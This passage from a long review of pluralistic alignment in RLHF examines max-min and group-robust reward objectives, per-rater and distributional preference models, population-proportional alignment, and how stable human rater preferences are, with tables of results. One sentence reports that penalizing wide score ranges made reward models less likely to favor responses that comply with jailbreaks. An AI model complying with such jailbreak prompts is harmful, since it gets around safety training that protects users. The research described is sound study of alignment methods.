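
$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Learning the group rewards *r_u* doesn't require demographic records. The researchers fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign every rater to the model that best predicts that rater's labels, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. During the main training, the procedure repeatedly checks which group has the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

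In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favored positive film reviews and 20% favored short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the experiment did not test what happens when satisfying one group means satisfying another less.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 simulate raters with different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of the minority's choices. When majority raters outnumbered minority raters ten to one, it predicted 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models for three pairs of tastes and had GPT-4 judge how often each model beat the original Tulu2-7B by the smaller group's standards.

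| Pair of tastes | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Max-min did best for the smaller group in every case, with little or no loss for the larger one. But the paper describes learning the max-min rewards from an even mix of raters, so the single reward trained on 1:1 data is the fairer comparison. Balancing the data, which a group weight imitates, achieved about half to four fifths of the improvement on its own. Max-min's lead over the balanced single reward averages about 3 points across both groups and all three pairs. The test used only 50 prompts, so that lead is weak evidence.

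### Comparing scores between groups

To find the worst-served group, the training procedure has to compare scores across groups, but preference labels don't put those scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores within a group. Adding 5 to every score in the minority's reward model would therefore leave all of its predictions unchanged, but would stop the minority from ever counting as the worst-served group.

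The 80/20 example shows how much the result depends on where the zero is placed on each group's scale. The majority's labels imply that A scores 0.62 more than B, and the minority's imply that B scores 2.20 more than A. The table gives three ways of placing the zero. The last column shows how often a model would give answer A if it maximized the lower of the two groups' average scores, ignoring the KL penalty.

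| Response that scores zero | Majority's scores for A and B | Minority's scores for A and B | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The less-liked one | 0.62 and 0 | 0 and 2.20 | 78% |
| Neither (zero is halfway between) | 0.31 and −0.31 | −1.10 and 1.10 | 50% |
| The preferred one | 0 and −0.62 | −2.20 and 0 | 22% |

All three fit the labels equally well. The size of the gap also doesn't show how much people care, because it reflects how much a group's members agree. If the majority split 55 to 45 instead of 65 to 35, its gap would shrink to 0.20. On the scale in the first row, the model would then give A 92% of the time, so the majority would get its way more often because its members agreed less.

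Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, describe the general problem. A person's choices are consistent with many reward functions that differ only in their zero point and unit, yet doubling one person's rewards can change which policy is best overall. They object on these grounds to max-min objectives and to Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. One remedy is to set each party's worst achievable outcome at 0 and its best at 1. In the example, this gives a 50–50 mix of answers. This scaling is not neutral, because it assumes that the two groups have equal stakes in the prompt, which the argument from harm denies.

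Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only rankings. One such method, the proportional veto core, lets any *x*% of people who agree rule out *x*% of the possible policies. If a policy is the percentage of the time the model gives A, the 46 people who prefer B can rule out everything above 54%, and the 54 who prefer A can rule out everything below 54%. The model therefore gives A 54% of the time. This method doesn't need a common scale or groups, and it protects the minority from losing completely, but it gives nobody extra weight.

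*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining preferences all amount to adding up people's utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. So a developer who picks a different formula is still choosing a unit. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) finds that learning from data is about equally hard whether the goal is the average, the Nash product or the welfare of the worst-off party, so statistical difficulty doesn't settle which goal to use.

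The choice of rule may matter less on some tasks. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a system that ranked candidate statements by the mean, the product or the minimum of the predicted individual scores. When people rated the results, only one comparison between the rules differed clearly from chance. But the system was designed to write statements that people could agree on, a task where one would expect the rules to differ least.

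### Newer group-robust methods

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied a worst-case goal to DPO. Its method adds the group's name to the prompt and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, so nobody has to pick a weight by hand. On survey answers from five countries, the method improved results for the worst-served country. Its lead over simple weighting by group size was smaller in simulations where groups differed only in size than in those where they also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn.

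A group's loss can be high because the model predicts its preferences badly, or because its members disagree with each other. In the 80/20 example, no model can get the majority's average loss below about 0.65, because its members split 65 to 35. The minority's loss could be as low as 0.33. If the model can fit each group separately, the majority has the largest loss and gets the extra weight, even after the model has learned the 65/35 split. The model could then predict that 47% of the minority prefer A, when the true figure is 10%, without raising the worst-case loss.

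Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by comparing each group with the best result achievable for that group. Their measure, distortion, divides the welfare a group would get from its own best fixed mix of responses by the welfare it actually gets. They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Under their method, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a standard method that serves everyone the same mix. Serving the four coffees equally often, which requires no training, gave 1.12, better than the standard method. Their method does better partly because it can serve different coffees to different groups, which a developer can't do if everyone has to get the same answer.

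*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes judging each response against the reward structure of its own preference group instead of reweighting the samples.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), short for Pareto fairness optimization, aims to help the minority without making the majority worse off. It first trains a reward model on everyone's labels, and in practice this model suits the majority. It then continues training a copy on the minority's labels alone. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the score gap between each pair of responses, using the first model's gap for majority raters and the copy's gap for minority raters. The final model takes the user's identity and past choices as input but needs no group label.

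The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In both, the minority consists of users with rare preferences.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| With user information | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
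| With user information and extra minority weight | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

PAFO improves greatly on the standard model, but most of the gain comes from knowing who the user is. Simple weighting trails PAFO by less than 2 points for the minority on both datasets, though on DSP it lowers the majority's score by about 2 points. The model can fit both groups' preferences because it gives the same response different scores for different users. If everyone had to get the same answer, as in the 80/20 example, one group could not gain without the other losing. Zhao and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show how a chatbot trained on those rewards would behave.

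### Small groups and group labels

A pure max-min objective does not depend on group size. If the minority made up 2% of the raters instead of 20%, the objective would still give it its preferred answer half the time on the 0-to-1 scale. To produce the same tie by weighting, a developer would have to count each minority label about 18 times, which would cut the effective sample size of 100 labels to about 24. The preferences of a very small group are also the hardest to estimate. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the error for a group of 2% is about three times the error for a group of 20%.

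Ramesh and colleagues concede that max-min can be "overly conservative" and may lower average performance. They offer a setting that trades the worst case against the average, but leave open how to tune it. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about tiny groups, but somebody still has to choose the setting's value. A limit on harm, as Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, is easier to defend because a developer can say what it protects people from.

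Most of these methods also require data on who belongs to which group. Gordon and colleagues warn that a useful jury may depend on private facts such as sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover from the data. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires the user's group memberships every time the model answers. PAFO needs group labels only during training, and MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from the raters' choices.

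Inferring groups from the labels works well for people who are outvoted, because the labels show who keeps losing, but it doesn't work for people who bear the harm. The minority in the GPT-2 experiment preferred short film reviews, and long ones don't harm them. A clustering algorithm can't distinguish such a group from one whose members lose something important, so a developer who wants to give extra weight for harm still has to find out who the raters are.

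## The case for modelling individuals instead of groups

Group weights treat the members of a group as interchangeable. In the example with 100 raters, 28 members of the majority group prefer B and 2 members of the minority prefer A, so a developer who assumed that people share their group's favorite would be wrong about 30 raters. Social scientists call this inference from a group's average to one of its members the ecological fallacy. Xu and Jurgens warn against it in work on rater disagreement and add that modelling raters' demographics may bring only limited gains.

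Some researchers conclude that demographic groups are the wrong unit to model. They propose learning what each rater prefers, looking for clusters in the labels themselves, or keeping the whole spread of opinion about a response. The jury-learning experiment partly supports this view, because information about individual raters improved its predictions much more than information about their groups alone did.

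### Predicting each rater

The most direct method gives every rater a separate predictor. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried this on 27,665 social-media posts, each labeled for hate speech by about three of 18 raters. A shared language model converts each post into a list of 768 numbers. Each of 18 small output layers, called heads, then predicts one rater's label. A head learns only from the posts its rater labeled, but the shared model learns from every label.

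The model used the majority of its 18 predictions as its final verdict. This matched the raters' majority better than a standard classifier trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms.) Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had supplied too few labels, and took about seven times as long to train.

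Predicting each rater's label and then taking a vote may work better than predicting the majority label directly, because majority labels can be inconsistent. If different panels judge two posts containing the same insult, one panel may call its post hateful while the other does not. Each rater's own labels are likely to be more consistent. The developer can also try several ways of combining the predictions without retraining the model.

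The method needs a lot of labels from each person. On a second dataset, in which 82 raters identified emotions in Reddit comments, it beat the standard classifier on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine of those raters had given fewer than 1,000 labels, and some had provided no examples of a given emotion for the method to learn from. Without those 29 raters, it did better than the standard classifier on four of the six, though by small margins. In PRISM, by comparison, each participant's ratings yield about 41 preference pairs.

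### Personal rewards and learned clusters

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, reduce the number of labels each person has to give by assuming that people care about the same features of a response to different degrees. Rater *i*'s reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

$$r_i(x, y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x, y)$$

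where ψ is a short list of features learned from everyone's labels, and θ_i is a list of the weights that rater *i* puts on them. Suppose a language model describes each response with 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 raters. Fitting a separate weight on every number for every rater takes about 4.1 million parameters. With ten shared features that are simple combinations of those numbers, it takes about 51,000.

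Park and colleagues prove that the error in a personal reward comes from both the shared features and the person's own weights. The error in the shared features shrinks as the total number of labels grows. The error in the weights shrinks only as that person gives more labels, and halving it takes four times as many. The shared features don't need retraining for a new user, but the user has to make some comparisons before getting a personal reward.

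The proof also assumes that raters' weights are spread fairly evenly over all the features. That assumption fails if only a few raters care about something, and the shared features may then leave it out. The personal rewards could therefore miss a rare preference, much as a pooled reward does.

Training a language model for every person may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose sorting raters into clusters, much as MaxMin-RLHF does, but training a separate language model for each cluster. With more clusters, each model fits its raters better but has fewer labels to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) likewise clusters raters by how far they agree. A cluster's average can still hide differences among its members, but they have at least given similar answers, which people of the same age or gender may not have done.

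### Keeping the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each score, instead of a single score. The method doesn't require a record of which rater gave which label.

Labels can reveal this range because a divisive response has an unusual record of wins and losses. Suppose half the raters love response X and half hate it, while everyone finds response Y mediocre. X wins half its comparisons with a good response and half with a poor one, while Y always loses to the good response and always beats the poor one. Both win half their comparisons overall, so a pooled fit would score them equally, but only a wide range of scores can explain X's record. Labels on a single pair of responses can't reveal the range, since a 54 to 46 split fits either a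 small gap between two uncontroversial responses or a larger gap between two divisive ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The data given to the model did not label which standard applied, but the model still detected the conflict between them. When the researchers penalized any response with a wide range of scores, the reward model became much less likely to favor responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

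That test involved two sets of instructions, and disagreement between people may be harder to detect. A wide range can also come from careless labels, because random errors count as hidden context. At most, a wide range shows that people disagree about a response, not who objects to it or why.

None of these methods requires demographic records, but they make other demands.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed when the model is in use |
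|---|---|---|
| One head per rater | Rater IDs and many labels from each rater | A rule for combining the predictions |
| Personal rewards | Rater IDs and some labels from each rater | Some comparisons from each new user |
| Learned clusters | Rater IDs and enough labels to place each rater | A way to place each user in a cluster |
| Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons, without rater IDs | A rule for responses with a wide range of scores |

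### How predictable individual raters are

Modelling individuals helps only if the model can predict what they want. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to eight of a person's earlier judgments and asked them to predict that person's choices on new comparisons from HH-RLHF. The 32 trained raters could prefer either response or answer "neutral". Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58% of the labels for harmlessness and 56% for helpfulness in the researchers' recommended setup, which includes the raters' spoken explanations of their earlier choices. Without any examples from the rater, it predicted 48% and 50%.

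Averaged over all the setups, however, the models did not clearly do better than always predicting a rater's most common label. Between a fifth and a quarter of the labels differed from the majority's choice for that comparison. The models predicted 37% of these labels correctly for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. The raters who most often disagreed with the majority were also the hardest to predict.

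This seriously weakens the case for individual modelling, because pooling serves those raters worst. Newer language models might do better. Using more than eight examples might also help, although He and colleagues found that accuracy improved little after four.

### Answering in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, a method that protects people with minority preferences without predicting what any one person wants. It uses pooled comparisons to work out how many raters, whatever their demographic group, could share each first choice, and then gives answers roughly in proportion to those numbers.

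Everyone in a response's camp picks it in every comparison. The camp therefore can't be larger than the smallest share of votes that the response gets against any rival. If *u* is this upper limit, the model gives response *i* with probability

$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ preferred to } j)$$

In the 80/20 example, the limits are 54% for A and 46% for B. They add up to 100%, so the model gives A 54% of the time. The method also works well in the earlier example where five people rank three colors. Red gets every vote against green but only 40% against blue, so its limit is 40%. Blue's limit is 60%. Green gets no votes against red, so its limit is zero. The model would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which matches the five people's first choices.

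An exact match is not always possible, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C. In the first population, a third of people rank them ABC, a third BAC and a third CAB. In the second, two thirds rank them ABC and one third CBA. In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with two thirds of the vote.

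| Response | First choices, first population | First choices, second population | Upper limit | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 33% | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| C | 33% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

A method that uses only the comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations, so it cannot match both. The model's mixture is a compromise in which every group gets its favorite at least three quarters as often as the group's size would justify. As a result of this compromise, the model gives B a quarter of the time in the second population, although B is nobody's first choice there.

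### The two new axioms

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a condition that a method should satisfy, which they also call population-proportional alignment. The model must give each camp's favorite response with a probability of at least α times that camp's share of the population, where α is above zero. In the example with two populations, α is 0.75. Standard RLHF without a KL penalty fails the condition because it always gives the response with the highest score, so the other camps' favorites have zero probability.

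For their method, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the upper limits, so a developer can calculate a guarantee from the comparisons alone. The guarantee can be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/*M* for every population, where *M* is the number of responses. With 20 responses, the guarantee is at most a tenth of each camp's share.

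Their other axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a camp can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose 30% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A pooled fit puts A first. If the 45% falsely rank A last, B comes first instead, and a model that maximizes the score will always give B. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the same lie raises B's probability from 36% to 45%, which is the camp's true share. In general, a camp with share *w* can still gain by lying, but it can't push its favorite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2, which is 60% for a camp of 20%.

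### How the method performed

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF always recommended one film, which people preferred to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time, but the method gave every camp at least 49% of its share. On average, a camp that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and less than 0.1 under a nearly proportional version of the new method. Developers can adjust a setting to shift the model from proportional answers towards always giving the response with the highest limit.

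The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated preferences in which 80% of raters wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. With only two options, α should in theory be 1. When raters disagreed over friendly and unfriendly answers, the trained model reached 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO. When they disagreed over answers for schoolchildren and answers for PhD students, it reached 0.14, compared with 0.13. For a group of 20%, an α of 0.14 means getting its kind of answer about 3% of the time. The researchers say that the language model they used to classify the answers added noise, and they describe the results as initial evidence, but these figures are little evidence that the method works in a chatbot.

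### One answer per user

Even if the method worked perfectly, it might not please many people. A user gets one answer to a question, and a model that gives A 54% of the time has no information about whether that user prefers A. The table shows how many of the 100 raters would get the answer they prefer if they were the users.

| What the model does | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone |
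|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 65% | 10% | 54% |
| Gives A 54% of the time | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Gives each group its more popular answer | 65% | 90% | 70% |
| Gives each person their own favorite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Proportional answers satisfy slightly fewer people than always giving A does. They are fairer to the minority, but much of that fairness comes from giving majority members answers they don't want. Giving each group its more popular answer does better on every measure, despite the ecological fallacy, because a rough guess about the user is better than none. Personal answers do best, but the last row assumes perfect predictions, and the PersonaJudge results suggest that predictions are still far from perfect.

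Personalization also can't settle decisions that people have to share. A forum either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a rule about whether a chatbot will help to write propaganda affects people who never use it. For these decisions, a developer who has predicted everyone's preferences still has to combine them. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a majority vote, so raters with unusual opinions are still outvoted. Park and colleagues offer a family of rules that runs from the average reward to the lowest, so the developer must still choose between pooling and a max-min objective.

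Some of these rules give individual raters a great deal of power over the result. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters state what share of support each of two answers should get. All but one give the first answer 20%, and the last rater gives it 60%. The rule takes the lowest support that anyone gives each answer, which is 20% for the first and 40% for the second, and rescales the two figures to add up to 100%, so the first answer gets 33%. But if the last rater reports 87% for the first answer, the lowest support for the second falls to 13%, and the first gets the 60% that rater wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the loss their reports impose on others, which would make honesty the best strategy, though they acknowledge that most RLHF projects don't do this.

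It is also hard to hold anyone to account for learned clusters. A demographic group has a name, a share of the population that anyone can look up, and members who can complain if a model serves them badly, while a cluster has only a number, and people may move between clusters when the developer changes how many there are. To find out whether a clustered model serves older people worse, the developer would still have to record ages.

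### Keeping groups but allowing for differences within them

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to keep recognizable groups without assuming that their members agree. Their method predicts how a country's people would answer a survey question. A language model picks the relevant attributes from a fixed list, and these define groups such as religious women over 60. The model then writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The method averages the predictions within each group and then combines the group averages.

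The weights are used only in this last step, so a developer can change them without running the model again. Wu and colleagues compared population weights, equal weights for every group, and inverse weights that favor small groups on 28,763 country-question pairs. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual answers, where 0 is a perfect match. With the model Qwen3-14B, the distance was 0.284 for population weights and 0.276 for both of the others. An earlier method that makes one prediction for each broad community had a distance of 0.337.

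Differences within groups mattered more than the weights. In a test with another model, writing only one perspective per group raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31. This supports the objection to treating groups as uniform, but it also suggests that developers can address that objection while still using groups.

The success of equal weights does not justify giving every group an equal say. A country's survey result already reflects the size of its groups, so accurate predictions for each group, weighted by the correct population shares, would reproduce it. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, which helps to explain why giving those groups less weight reduced the error. The population weights were also approximate, because the method multiplies the shares for each attribute as if age, religion and education were unrelated.

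The inverse weighting was also a weak test of favoring small groups. It weights each group by the share of the population outside it, so a group that makes up 1% of the population gets only a tenth more weight than one that makes up 10%. The results concern survey opinions that a language model predicted, and Wu and colleagues warn that such predictions can reproduce stereotypes and should not replace consulting the people concerned.

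## How much disagreement is stable

Giving a group's labels more weight amplifies its mistakes as well as its preferences, so weighting helps only to the extent that the labels reflect preferences the raters hold.

Disagreement has at least four sources, and they call for different remedies.

| Source | Example | Would the rater repeat the label? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and fatigue | A tired rater misses a factual error | Often not | Shorter sessions, repeated labels |
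| Unclear tasks | Two raters read the prompt differently | Only if they read it the same way again | Clearer prompts and instructions |
| Taste in style | One rater likes brief answers and another likes detail | Probably | Fitting the answer to the user |
| Differences in values | Raters disagree about whether a model should refuse | Probably | A decision about whose preferences count |

Group weights suit differences in values, and perhaps taste where it follows group lines. They can't fix slips or unclear tasks.

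Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the type of task to judge whether disagreement is noise or information. Disagreement about the number of words in a document is noise because there is one right answer. When raters identify sexist language, they draw on their beliefs and experience, so their disagreement carries information, though they still make mistakes. Kraus and Kroll also warn against removing disagreement with ever stricter rules. They describe a study of television violence in which detailed guidelines produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

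### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of the disagreements they found in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. They developed ten categories from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset, and three of the researchers coded 50 more from each to check their agreement. A comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

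| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

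Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one comparison, raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from unclear prompts or response style and reflect individual preferences more than raters' mistakes.

Most of the cases have a sensible explanation, which is evidence against treating disagreement as noise. There is also evidence against seeing it as mainly a conflict of values. The four kinds of refusal would account for at most 45% of the cases in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2, even if they never overlapped. Other disagreements are about style, such as a chatbot's use of headings, which few people would consider a matter of justice.

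The evidence against the view that disagreement is noise is weaker than it looks, though. None of the study's ten categories covers labeling mistakes by raters, and the one for errors covers mistakes in the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a plausible reason for a careless label. The study shows what raters could reasonably disagree about, but not whether they would give the same labels if asked again.

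### Asking the same person twice

Showing raters the same comparison again directly tests whether their preferences are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two chatbot responses to one of their own queries. Only one response drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

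Some changes were to or from "about the same" rather than reversals. Participants gave that answer in 18% of the study's judgments. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%.

Still, these figures change how one should read agreement between people. Suppose each label has a probability *e* of being a slip that reverses the rater's real preference. The same rater then gives matching labels on two occasions with probability

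$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate could arise if they shared every preference but mislabeled about 16% of items at random, or if they made no mistakes but had different preferences. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing how often raters agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves when they label the same item again. If their preferences were identical, the two rates would be equal.

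Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured both kinds of agreement on a different subject. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the scenarios in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial scenarios and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones.

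Answers to one controversial scenario split 53 to 47, so two answers from different people would match only about half the time. On average, each person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. For someone who answered by tossing a coin, that figure would be about 59% over 20 presentations, because one side usually comes up slightly more often than the other. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled opinions.

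This is the best evidence here that an even split can reflect real disagreement. But it's easier to apply a fixed rule to patients described by five features than to two long responses, so preference labels are probably less stable.

### Whether similar prompts are a fair test

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels do not record preferences. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

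Most preference datasets contain few repeats, so the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with identical prompts scoring 1. In PRISM, they kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 and called a pair inconsistent if the rater's scores differed by 15 or more points out of 100.

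The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs by this test, but the same table gives an overall rate of 136 in 683, or 20%. The median seems to come from a larger pool described in an appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs conflicted.

Neither figure is a fair measure of consistency, because similar prompts can have different responses, which a rater is supposed to score differently. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. The larger pool probably also includes many pairs with the same prompt but different responses, because PRISM participants scored up to four models' responses to each prompt. The conflict rates in the appendix fit this explanation. If the test measured inconsistency, pairs with closer prompts should conflict less often, but 55% of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 conflicted, compared with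 about 52% of those between 0.6 and 0.9.

The strongest evidence from PRISM comes from 44 pairs of scores where the prompt, response and model were all the same. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 pairs involved no real preference, and that in 14 the rater formed a preference on the spot. But they selected these pairs because the scores conflicted, so the pairs can't show how often raters repeat a score.

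Scores also depend on the earlier conversation. A rater may give "You're welcome" a low score because the advice before it was bad. Scores can also change when preferences don't. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the responses in the same order, which is what RLHF uses.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Two of its prompts ask, in different words, how to find security weaknesses in an app. The two prompts had average ratings of 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. This is better evidence of inconsistency, because the similar averages suggest that raters as a group saw no difference in harm.

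### Whether removing inconsistent raters changes the result

The paper's appendix doesn't support its claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. In its simulation of five-person panels, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms appears to have 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%. The two counts together come to 18.7% of 150, so the published figure may combine them. Some flips would also happen by chance, since two random panels of five often disagree on a closely divided prompt.

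This part of the paper uses "inconsistent" differently, to describe raters whose scores vary a lot within a theme, such as privacy, compared with their scores in general. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme could count as inconsistent.

The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half would therefore shift the dataset towards stricter judgments, in effect weighting raters by their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

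### How the question changes the answer

Preferences can also depend on how a researcher asks for them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF in two ways. They scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and at another time they chose between the two responses or answered "none".

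Agreement between students was about the same in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for preferences worked out from the scores and 0.40 for direct choices. But a student's scores and direct choice gave the same result only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' direct choices matched (59%). Ties explain much of the mismatch, since students often gave both responses the same score. The scores favored one response and the direct choice favored the other in only 12% of the cases.

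The format also affected which comparisons looked contested. The researchers called a comparison ambiguous if its two raters were far apart. The overlap between the comparisons that were ambiguous in each format was 0.25, where 1 would mean the two sets were identical and about 0.11 would be expected if they were unrelated. With only two raters per comparison, chance explains part of the mismatch. Even so, a developer who wants to give a group extra weight on contested prompts could get a different list of prompts by changing the format.

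Other work has found that the rating format also affects how much raters agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters judged 612 pairs of images. At least four out of five agreed on 66% of the pairs when they compared the images directly, but on only 53% when the researchers inferred their preferences from separate scores for each image.

A forced choice can create disagreement between people who would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged three responses to each prompt. Both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers to a question about the country's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses had majority support.

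The 79% figure is weak evidence of several valid points of view, although Chua and colleagues interpret it that way. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that people often accept several answers. A developer who forces them to pick one will record many weak preferences, which were less stable in the memory study.

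### When raters share the same bad conditions

Independent slips matter less as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a case where slips would not be independent. Raters who work under stress or see a lot of distressing material might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a comforting response by δ, the share of all labels favoring comforting responses rises by *f*δ, however many labels the developer collects. If *f* is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 percentage points.

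Shared conditions also reduce how much information each new rater adds. Suppose 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and labels within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1. The formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1, so the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and most of its evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation. But the possibility matters for group weights because, if most of a group's raters work for one contractor, a developer can't separate the group's preferences from the effects of the job, and giving the group's labels more weight amplifies both.

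There is some evidence that timing affects agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters who labeled the same tweet within a minute of one another had a kappa of 0.98, while kappa was 0.33 lower for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. But the long gaps mostly occurred in later batches, when the raters were also under academic pressure, so the delay itself may not have caused the lower agreement.

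### What error does to a gap between groups

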